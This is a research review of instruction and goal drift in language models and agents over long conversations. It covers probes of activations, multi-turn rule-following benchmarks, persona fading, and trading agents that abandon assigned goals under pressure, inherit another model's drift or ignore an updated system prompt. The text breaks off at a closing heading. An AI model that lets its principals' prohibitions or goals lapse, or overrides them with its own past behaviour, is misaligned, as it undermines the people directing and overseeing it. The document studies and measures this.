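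A third test gave less clear results. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, and GPT-4o mini in all of them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden choice. But when they told GPT-4o which object to use at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. The model had no hidden choice to remember in that condition, so most of the failures must have some other cause.

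*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a similar guessing game in which the model's secret target changed from turn to turn unless it was in the context. According to a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, no agent that can rely only on the public conversation can both keep a secret and stay consistent with it. Intuitively, if the conversation determines the secret, the other player can work it out, and if it doesn't, the agent's answers can switch between possible secrets.

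These failures affect decisions an agent makes during a task, but not a user's prohibition, which is in the text from the start. If the agent postpones a risky database change at step 50 but never writes down that the change is still waiting for approval, there may be no record of that for later steps to use. A private notepad solves the problem only while its contents stay in the context.

### Reading goals and failures from activations

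Other researchers look for the goal itself by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some fact, such as where the agent is trying to go. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from simpler information in the activations.

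Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, as it moved through mazes towards a marked square. From activations in a middle layer, a two-layer probe identified about 70% of the maze's cells correctly. In mazes of 15 by 15 squares, the probe's top prediction for the goal was on average less than two squares from the true position. A linear probe was much less accurate, at 39% compared with 76% for the two-layer probe in mazes of 11 by 11, so either the model stores the map nonlinearly or the two-layer probe computed part of the map itself.

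The goal became harder to find after the model had reasoned about its move, with the share of cells that the probe identified falling from 75% to 60%. A second probe predicted the agent's coming moves all at once. Its accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after, but its accuracy on the next five moves together was higher before reasoning, at 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues also tried a larger probe, which should have done better if the probe was solving the maze itself, but it did not do so consistently.

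The activations just before a move contain less information about the destination and more about the move, even though the agent is still heading for the same place. The weaker trace of the goal is therefore not a sign of drift here.

Arghal and colleagues then used activation patching to test which activations affect the model's moves. They ran the model on a maze and on a version with the agent or the goal moved, and copied activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer at the tokens they had probed did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once, at either the tokens that spell out the maze or the token just before the move. Evidently, a probe can sometimes decode the goal from activations that do not control behaviour.

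*Goal-Drift Probes* tests whether probes can predict failure in ALFWorld agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. One set of probes identified the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy. Another predicted three steps in advance whether a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

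A probe of this kind could score well just by detecting the step number, since late steps occur more often in runs that are going badly. Mehta and Datta had this problem with a probe for their plan signal, because the signal depended heavily on the step number and their model's activations revealed that number almost perfectly. For the failure probes, the researchers removed all the information about the step number that a linear method could find, and the AUC stayed at 0.939 or higher in every layer. The probes also did far better than probes trained on shuffled labels, random projections of the activations or the agent's visible behaviour alone. On separately collected runs, the AUC fell to between 0.88 and 0.91, which is probably closer to what a user of such a monitor could expect.

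These controls make the signal hard to dismiss, but they do not show that it measures the loss of a goal. An agent may be about to fail because it cannot find the kettle, even though its activations still contain the task. The probes found essentially one "about to fail" direction for all types of failure, which fits general difficulty with the task at least as well as it fits a lost goal. In *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), successful and failing runs in a simulated science environment began to diverge at step 3, far too early for a long context to be the cause.

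### Holding a goal or rebuilding it

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer uses information from earlier tokens only through its cache. If a feature stays active for 300 tokens in a row, the model has computed it 300 times. In this sense, a transformer stores only the cache and recomputes its goal at each token.

The model may rebuild the goal by rereading the original instruction each time, or by relying on later tokens whose keys and values already reflect the instruction and carry the goal forward. These two possibilities lead to different predictions.

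| Change or observation | If the model rereads the instruction | If later tokens relay it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes only the instruction's entries from the cache | It stops affecting the agent | It goes on affecting the agent, at least for a while |
| Someone deletes its text and the model processes the rest afresh | It stops affecting the agent | It stops too, unless later text restates or implies it |
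| A long stretch of irrelevant text follows | Little changes if the right cue still finds it | It may weaken as the model copies it again and again |
| A probe finds no trace of it between uses | This is normal | This is a warning sign |

The patching results fit rereading fairly well, since the tokens that spell out the maze were one of the few places where a change affected the next move. But the model's input included the full maze at every step, so the agent had little need to relay anything. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in agents, also counts against simple fading, as drift was low when the researchers filled the gap with a single repeated token. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes a more elaborate kind of rebuilding. To work out the final order of shuffled items, transformers combined neighbouring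 moves into groups and then combined the groups, instead of updating the order after each move. In practice, models probably both reread and relay, and the balance may differ between a simple prohibition and a complicated plan.

Compaction corresponds to the second row of the table because the model reads the summary from scratch. The distinction matters more for systems that evict single tokens from the cache, where a relayed rule could survive after its own text is evicted. Replay pairing would reveal more about recurrent and hybrid models, whose recurrent state could carry a goal, than about a pure transformer.

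If the model rereads the database rule only when a database command comes up, a monitoring probe could find no trace of the rule during other work without anything being wrong. To detect a problem, the probe would have to run as the agent writes the command.

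## Controlled conversations

Researchers have to check a model's replies to learn whether it still follows an instruction, because recordings of its activations can show only that it holds information about the instruction. In the basic experiment, the experimenter gives a rule in the first turn, continues with requests that don't mention it, and checks whether each reply obeys it. In most of these tests the model can still read the rule at every turn, so a failure usually means that the model neglected the rule or that something else in the conversation overrode it.

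*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this test. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, one playing the user and the other the assistant. Each copy had its own system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation. One assistant, for example, always had to reply in French. Li and colleagues scored each round of the finished conversation by replacing the user's message in that round with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and having a program estimate how likely it was that the assistant's answer was in French. The test questions never became part of the conversation, so they could not remind the model of its rule in later rounds. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the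 other copy's.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift was caused by fading attention to the system prompt. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the growing text had diluted attention uniformly, the decline would have been smooth. They presented the link as a hypothesis because they had only seen attention and compliance decline together. Boosting attention to the prompt improved the trade-off between following it and performing well in general. This suggests that attention affects compliance, but it doesn't show that fading attention caused the drift.

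### Fifty turns with one rule or three

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended the design to 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chat logs and kept only those that models usually broke when not asked to follow them, which removes most accidental compliance. Simulated users with different jobs and routines asked the questions, and another model judged each reply. A reply succeeded only if it satisfied every rule in force.

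| How the rules arrived | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at turn 1 | 26% | no more than 12% |
| Three rules at turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at turn 1, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure overstates forgetting because these conversations had one rule to follow at turn 1 and three by turn 50. Suppose a model follows any single rule 90% of the time at turn 1 and 65% of the time at turn 50. If its failures are independent, it follows all three rules only 27% of the time at turn 50. Measured accuracy has then fallen by more than 60 percentage points, although the rate for any single rule has fallen by only 25.

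A fairer comparison is between conversations with the same number of rules at the same turn. Conversations that received three rules one at a time had lower accuracy after the third rule arrived than conversations that had all three from the start. Adding rules one at a time therefore seems to make them harder to follow, even though the later ones are more recent.

When a new rule replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation, so a long history had not left the models generally unable to follow rules. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn, possibly because the history now contained many replies written under the old rule.

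Some of the decline may have occurred because the model no longer had the rule in its context. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software used a sliding window, which could remove a rule given in turn 1. This cannot explain the 27% fall in the conversations with random changes, where every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns. The judge's errors may also contribute. In a separate check, it wrongly marked 11.5% of replies that followed the rules as violations. Such errors lower the scores, but they would create a decline only if they became more frequent later in the conversation.

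Two tests that included stronger models found little or no decline. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations of four to ten turns and scored only the last reply. Models followed rules from the opening turn as often as rules stated just before that reply. They passed fewer tasks when they had to follow more rules at once, averaging 33.4% with one formatting rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, although they followed each individual rule about as often however many there were.

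Zhu and Yuan, who used forked conversations to test reciting a rule separately from following it, also found that the average success rate barely changed. Seven models succeeded in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test, six of them followed their rules in 94.4% of cases at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 replies at each point, the difference between turns 12 and 50 is only three replies. All five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved counting something within the reply, so they may be counting errors rather than signs that the model had stopped applying the rule.

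Xu and colleagues' results may disagree with the 50-turn results because of the length of the conversations, the models, or who wrote the earlier assistant replies. In the 50-turn test, a model could accumulate violations of its own and then imitate them. This could not happen in Xu and colleagues' test, where the earlier replies were fixed text from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

### Requirements and prohibitions

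A database prohibition is an omission constraint (a rule against doing something), and some evidence suggests that these fade faster than commission constraints (rules that require doing something). *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models in a simulated debugging session. At turn 2, the model read a policy file containing three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. At a later turn (5 to 25), the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

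Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest contrast. The table gives the percentage of reports that obeyed each rule in sessions without extra tools to pad the context, with 30 trials per turn.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit label | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
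| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The study's headline result is that "omission compliance" fell from 73% to 33% while commission compliance stayed at 100%, but these figures compare one prohibition, the bullet-point rule, with one requirement, the incident number. At turn 16, at least 77% of reports still followed each of the other four prohibitions, and compliance with three of them barely declined. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule also fell, from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, but it omitted the required audit label from more than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke the bullet-point rule twice in 363 trials and broke no other rule.

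One explanation for the contrast is self-reinforcement. Each time the model includes the incident number, it adds another example to copy. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such example, but using them does, so a bulleted list at turn 10 may encourage another at turn 16. Gamage favours attention dilution as the main cause of the decline, partly because some requirements were unstable early on despite having the same chance to reinforce themselves. But the experiment does not separate the two explanations. To do that, Gamage suggests replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that all follow the rule and seeing whether later replies still break it.

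The experiment tested whether the amount of extra text caused models to break rules. In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also had trials with 20 descriptions of monitoring equipment, similar in length. The cloud tools raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini and 7.3 in Llama. The amount of text accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so the rest apparently came from the text's subject. Gamage didn't run this control on the models that showed the clearest difference between prohibitions and requirements.

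The extra tools cannot be the main reason that Mistral followed the bullet-point rule less often as the conversation went on. They lowered compliance at turn 5 from 73% to 50%, but at turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without them.

The difference between prohibitions and requirements also fails to generalise. In a preregistered replication, DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed a requirement in none of the sessions at ten turns and a prohibition in 39%, the reverse of the Mistral result. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave models a formatting rule and extra work in a single prompt and found another reversal. Compliance held up well for rules against commas or particular words but fell most for rules about how to end the reply, dropping by 50 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3.1 when the prompt also contained a maths problem. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban on commas at every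 token it writes, whereas it must remember a closing phrase until it has finished the rest. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the size of any one drop is uncertain.

How long a rule lasts may depend more on the models' ordinary habits than on the rule's wording. Models tend to use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports, but they can easily avoid the word "however". If so, an agent might keep obeying a ban on altering a production database during routine work, because it doesn't habitually alter databases. It would be more likely to break the ban when a failed test makes the forbidden command the obvious next step. Gamage presents the formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with the two declines at similar rates.

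### A return to default behaviour

Assigning a model a character shows more clearly what replaces an instruction when it fades. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, and built dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and attached test questions there. They could then compare answers to the same questions after histories of different lengths, without the questions affecting the dialogue.

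The models sounded less like their characters as the dialogues grew longer. The decline was larger when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked about the character's life and tastes. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the persona was still in context. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved from the character's traits towards the answers they gave without a persona.

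Reverting to default behaviour can make a model safer. Models given a persona were at first more willing to answer harmful questions than the same models without one, but they refused more of these questions as the dialogue went on and the persona faded. The same process could also weaken extra prohibitions that a developer had written into the system prompt, because the default behaviour might not include them.

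### The shape of the decline

Models can stop following a rule gradually, suddenly or only up to a point, and an average over many conversations can hide which. Suppose every conversation has a 5% chance at each turn of breaking its rule for good. Each one goes from complete obedience to none in a single turn, but the average declines smoothly, with 60% still obeying after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. The experimenter needs to follow individual conversations to see the sudden changes.

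There is a little evidence of sudden failures. In an exploratory experiment with 26 dialogues, Llama-3.1-70B broke its instruction in 21, and in 20 of those the change was sharp, most often around turn 10. But the experiment is too small to establish a general pattern. Twelve of the dialogues put the model under adversarial pressure, and it broke its instruction in all 12. One of the two instructions was never to use contractions, and breaking such a rule can look sudden because a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't. The experiment also recorded activations only every five turns, so it is hard to distinguish a sudden change from one that takes several turns.

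Gamage's published compliance figures show how different groups of conversations behaved at turns 5, 10 and 25. They don't show how a single conversation changed, because they cover only the incident report in each trial, even though the program checked the rules at every turn from the third onwards.

A decline may also level off. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies moved away from a shared starting point towards a style typical of that model. The models reached similar styles when the experimenters repeated the debates or removed the assigned sides. In debates between different models, some pulled their partners towards their own style, much as Li and colleagues' assistants had taken on the simulated user's instructions. The study measured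 style and opinion, not obedience, but its results fit the idea that drift can stop once a model reaches its usual style.

Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25. If it kept falling exponentially at the same rate, it would be only about 0.15% by turn 100, but if the decline levelled off at turn 25, it would still be 20%. A test that ends at turn 25 cannot show which would happen. Neither level would be acceptable for a rule about something irreversible, but they imply different remedies. A stable 20% might mean that a fifth of conversations never break the rule, or that each reply has a one-in-five chance of obeying it.

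### Larger and newer models

None of these experiments separates the effect of model size from that of training. A larger model may also comply more often at the start without retaining rules for longer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 passed 14.8% of the formatting tasks at 4 billion parameters and 22.2% at 27 billion. These figures measure how often the models followed the rules, not how quickly compliance fell over turns, and the conversations showed no overall decline. Letting a model reason before answering helped more than increasing its size, raising the 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%.

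The 50-turn conversations provide some evidence that stronger models decline less. With random rule changes, only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 stayed above 70% accuracy throughout. They lost 9% and 13%, respectively, compared with an average loss of 27%. Size alone does not explain the ranking, because the 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss did not stay above 70%.

In other tests, some larger models did worse than smaller ones. In Gamage's trials, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 followed the rules almost perfectly, while the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 increasingly broke the bullet-point rule. Zhu and Yuan found that in two model pairs, the larger model failed slightly more often.

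| Model | Failures out of 125 | Success at turn 3 | Success at turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 92% | 96% |

These differences are too small to show that smaller models retain rules better, because with 25 cases at each turn, one reply changes the score by four percentage points. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the larger or more expensive version of a model must be more reliable over a conversation.

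The same caution applies to rankings between companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models at following Xu and colleagues' formatting rules, but it was by far the weakest of the seven models Zhu and Yuan tested, succeeding in 62.4% of cases overall. The tests used different rules and scoring methods, so a model that does well on one may be a poor choice for another kind of instruction.

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reported greater "identity drift" in larger models when pairs of identical models discussed 36 personal topics. This result doesn't show that larger models forget instructions sooner, because the models in that comparison had no assigned persona. Their answers to personality questionnaires changed during the conversation, but nobody had asked them to keep a particular identity. A larger model might simply respond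 more to what its partner has said.

The experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues suits the question better because it assigns a persona and includes a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The models range from 4 billion to 49 billion parameters, still well below the size of many models that people use as agents.

### Competing tasks and accidental reminders

A conversation adds work as well as distance from the original instruction. Mittal's tests show that added work alone can reduce compliance, because they use single prompts in which the rule is always close by. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed 89.3% of formatting rules when it had only the writing task, but 68.5% when it also had to solve five maths problems. But more problems did not always mean lower compliance, since o4-mini's fell to 71.1% with three problems but was 82.4% with five.

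Formatting rules also interfered with the tasks themselves. o4-mini's accuracy was 26.7% on sets of three maths problems with a formatting rule, whereas it averaged 93.3% on single tasks without one. This comparison overstates the rule's effect because the number of problems changed too. But it suggests that experimenters should check the quality of the work as well as whether the model follows the rule.

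A fair test of retention must therefore keep the final task the same and vary only how long ago the rule appeared. If the last question is harder than the first, the score may fall even though the model would have failed that question just as often at turn 1. Gamage's design handles this fairly well by asking for the same report at every depth. Replacing the old rule with a new one, as in the 50-turn test, also helps, because a sudden recovery in the score shows that the later questions were not impossible.

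Filler text can cause the opposite error by reminding the model of the rule. In the experiments on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the experimenters unintentionally repeated exact words from the rule in the unrelated conversation between the rule and the test, and longer conversations contained more of these repetitions. In the main experiment, 60.6% of replies were too ambiguous to classify, but most of that ambiguity disappeared in 200 further sessions with neutral filler. Zhu and Yuan guarded against this problem by checking that their filler shared almost no words with the rule.

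Some multi-turn tests measure an ability other than retention. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tests models on tasks whose requirements the user reveals a piece at a time. A model may guess at the missing details early on and then fail to correct its guess when the user supplies them. Because the model had no complete instruction at the start, a drop in performance relative to a single complete prompt does not show how quickly it forgets a rule that it received in full.

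### Repeating the rule

If compliance with a rule falls because the rule is far back in the conversation, the simplest remedy is to repeat it. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before the turn at which compliance falls below 50%, which means at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Gamage describes this as restoring compliance but reports no test of it. The threshold is also lenient, since a model at 50% compliance is already breaking the rule in half of its reports.

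*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four models rated the latest part of the conversation for 18 symptoms, and a change in the total score counted as drift.

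| What the student model received | Reduction in drift compared with no intervention |
|---|---|
| The full persona again | 35–38% |
| A two-sentence reminder to follow its persona | 22–27% |
| A correction tailored to its recent behaviour | 87% |

The first two methods worked about as well on a fixed schedule as when the software waited for signs of drift. The tailored correction was much more effective, but it had an advantage because another model wrote it after seeing which symptoms had become more or less visible in the ratings, and Leins and colleagues judged the result with the same rating system. The 87% therefore shows that models can correct a behaviour when someone measures it and points out the error, but it is less clear that the student had become more convincing in ways the ratings did not cover.

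None of the methods eliminated drift. Each message stayed in the context only while the student model wrote its next reply, so a permanent reminder might have had a longer effect. Zhu and Yuan also found that restating a rule after a failure fully restored compliance in only 49 of 79 cases. This fits their finding that models could usually recite the rules they broke, since repeating a rule helps less if the model has trouble applying it.

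Mittal reports a stronger recovery, to 90–100% compliance, after adding a prominent heading and a final reminder to the prompt. But this version also removed the original writing task, leaving only the rule and the added task. The model had less to do, so the gain cannot all be credited to the reminder.

Re-injection creates a problem when instructions change. Suppose a user forbids changes to the production database in the morning and approves one change in the afternoon. Software that keeps repeating the morning's rule may stop the agent from making the approved change. Zhu and Yuan tested this kind of conflict with seven models and five scenarios. The models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases when the system kept repeating it after the user had replaced it, and in none when the system updated its stored copy first.

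## Controlled experiments with agents

An agent's context consists mostly of its own work. Its earlier actions become examples that it may copy, and they change the files, accounts or holdings it works with next. Experiments with agents can therefore reveal failures that a conversation about travel plans cannot. Experimenters keep the instruction in the context throughout some of these experiments and remove or compress it in others.

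### A goal under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step was one quarter of trading. Each stock suited only one goal, so the agent could not serve both with the same money. It also received emails from unhappy investors and news about rivals succeeding with the opposite strategy, but none of these messages told it to change its goal.

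The drift score compares the agent with a baseline run without such pressure. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks and the agent under pressure puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. After 30 quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. But drift almost disappeared when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other completely. The agents may have been weighing the investors' concerns against an instruction that seemed to allow for those concerns, which is closer to overriding the instruction than forgetting it.

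In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal as a means to its real one, for instance by making profits until the firm reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. The longest such phase lasted 64 quarters and took more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held its goal almost perfectly for over 100,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never put new money into the wrong stocks, and its only lapse was leaving a few old holdings unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing the opposite goal. At the end of most of its runs under added pressure, it also stated a goal that differed from the one in its system prompt, although the prompt was still in its context.

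Filling the detour with one repeated token had produced little drift, so Arike and colleagues looked for a cause other than distance. Drift rose when they replaced the agent's replies during the detour with random strings, and rose further with more strings. They take this as a sign that agents copy patterns in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings cannot use its trading tools, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that copying can disable an agent, but it is weaker evidence of why an agent would competently pursue the wrong goal.

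They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini stayed closer to its goal when it continued a detour that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, while Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued one of GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. With a strongly worded profit goal and 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed essentially no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters, and had them manage the portfolio for ten more with the original goal still in the system prompt.

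Two further tests examined how much weight the models gave the system prompt. In one, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. In the other, a user message at the start contradicted the system prompt.

| Model | After taking over the drifted portfolio | When the system prompt changes | When a user contradicts the system prompt |
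|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal | Always follows the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal | Always follows the system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Returns partly | Usually adopts the new goal | Better than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopts some drift | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
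| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Returns partly | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Next best after the GPT-5 models |

Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit even though their only current instruction was to cut emissions. Fifteen quarters of their own past behaviour outweighed the instruction in their context. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models had missed the change or had detected it but stayed consistent with their earlier work. How well a model adheres to the system prompt also does not predict how well it resists drift inherited from another model. Qwen3 did fairly well when a user contradicted the prompt, but it readily continued GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

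Some of the measured drift came from inherited stocks that the models had not sold. After a history with a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the prompt spelled out that the budget included stocks already held, so a vague instruction can make a model look as if it is losing track of its goal.

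The takeover result also rests on limited evidence, since the main test used a single drifted history and ten runs per model. Most models recovered from the same kind of history in a second setting, where the agent managed a hospital queue and had to put insured patients first. Menon and colleagues suspect that the models recovered because this task was simpler. A triage agent can fix the queue by re-sorting it, while a portfolio manager has to undo earlier purchases. A coding agent that takes over a half-finished project is probably more like the portfolio manager.

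### Model size, past errors and reasoning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how long models can carry out a plan when they are given both the plan and the knowledge it requires. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned many common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total.

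If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The length H at which that chance falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a short test would barely detect, therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long. The formula has the same form as the one for a fading trace in a recurrent network, with the chance of a correct step replacing the fraction of the trace that survives each step.

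All except the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer in both families tested, Qwen3 from 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion. Comparing models within a family gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing unrelated chat models. However, the improvement was in accuracy at looking up and adding numbers, and none of the models had to remember a prohibition until it became relevant.

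Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not account for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the large models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

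Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their past answers were all correct or all wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, since the running total was all it needed from the past. Telling models to check their earlier work was much less reliable, because some ran out of context sooner and others made new mistakes while checking.

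Reasoning protected the models less fully in the trading experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered only partly even when they reasoned. A model can ignore a wrong total in its history, but a portfolio full of the wrong stocks remains a problem however carefully the agent reasons about the next purchase.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models completed no more than six, but with it GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, outperformed some larger models that use only attention. This suggests that a mostly recurrent design doesn't necessarily hurt performance on long tasks, although the models also differed in training.

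To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar was involved in about 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on simulated household tasks. They note that these judgements are subjective because it is often unclear which step of a real task was wrong.

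### More steps or more requirements

Longer tasks are usually also more demanding. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* deliberately lengthened tasks in more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It defines a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need, so repeating a failed command does not make a task longer. As tasks grew, failures of planning and memory, including forgotten constraints, made up a larger share of all failures.

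The experiment does not show that elapsed time caused this shift, because it lengthened tasks by adding necessary sub-tasks or by combining several tasks into one. Both methods also give the agent more to plan and remember. Another model classified the failures, after its labels were checked against human labels on 40 runs.

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) varied only the number of requirements, although its title suggests fading over time. Agents built the server side of the same web application from scratch, with every requirement in the first prompt. At the lowest level, the prompt specified only a web framework (a standard set of building blocks). Higher levels added one, two or all three of these requirements: how to organise the code, which database to use, and which library to query it with. The score below is the share of 291 behaviour checks that the application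 passed.

| Model and agent software | Framework only | One more requirement | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

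The eight stronger combinations of model and software lost 30 percentage points on average between the first column and the last. These scores measure how well the application worked, so the drop means it worked less well when the agent had to build it in a prescribed way. Dente and colleagues checked separately whether the agent followed the extra requirements. The most common cause of logical errors was faulty handling of the database.

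The amount of text does not explain the pattern either. With GPT-5-mini, OpenHands used almost 13 times as many tokens as Mini-SWE-Agent, yet its score fell by only half as many points with the extra requirements. So a developer who sees an agent do worse on a long, detailed job can't assume it has forgotten anything.

### When compaction drops the rule

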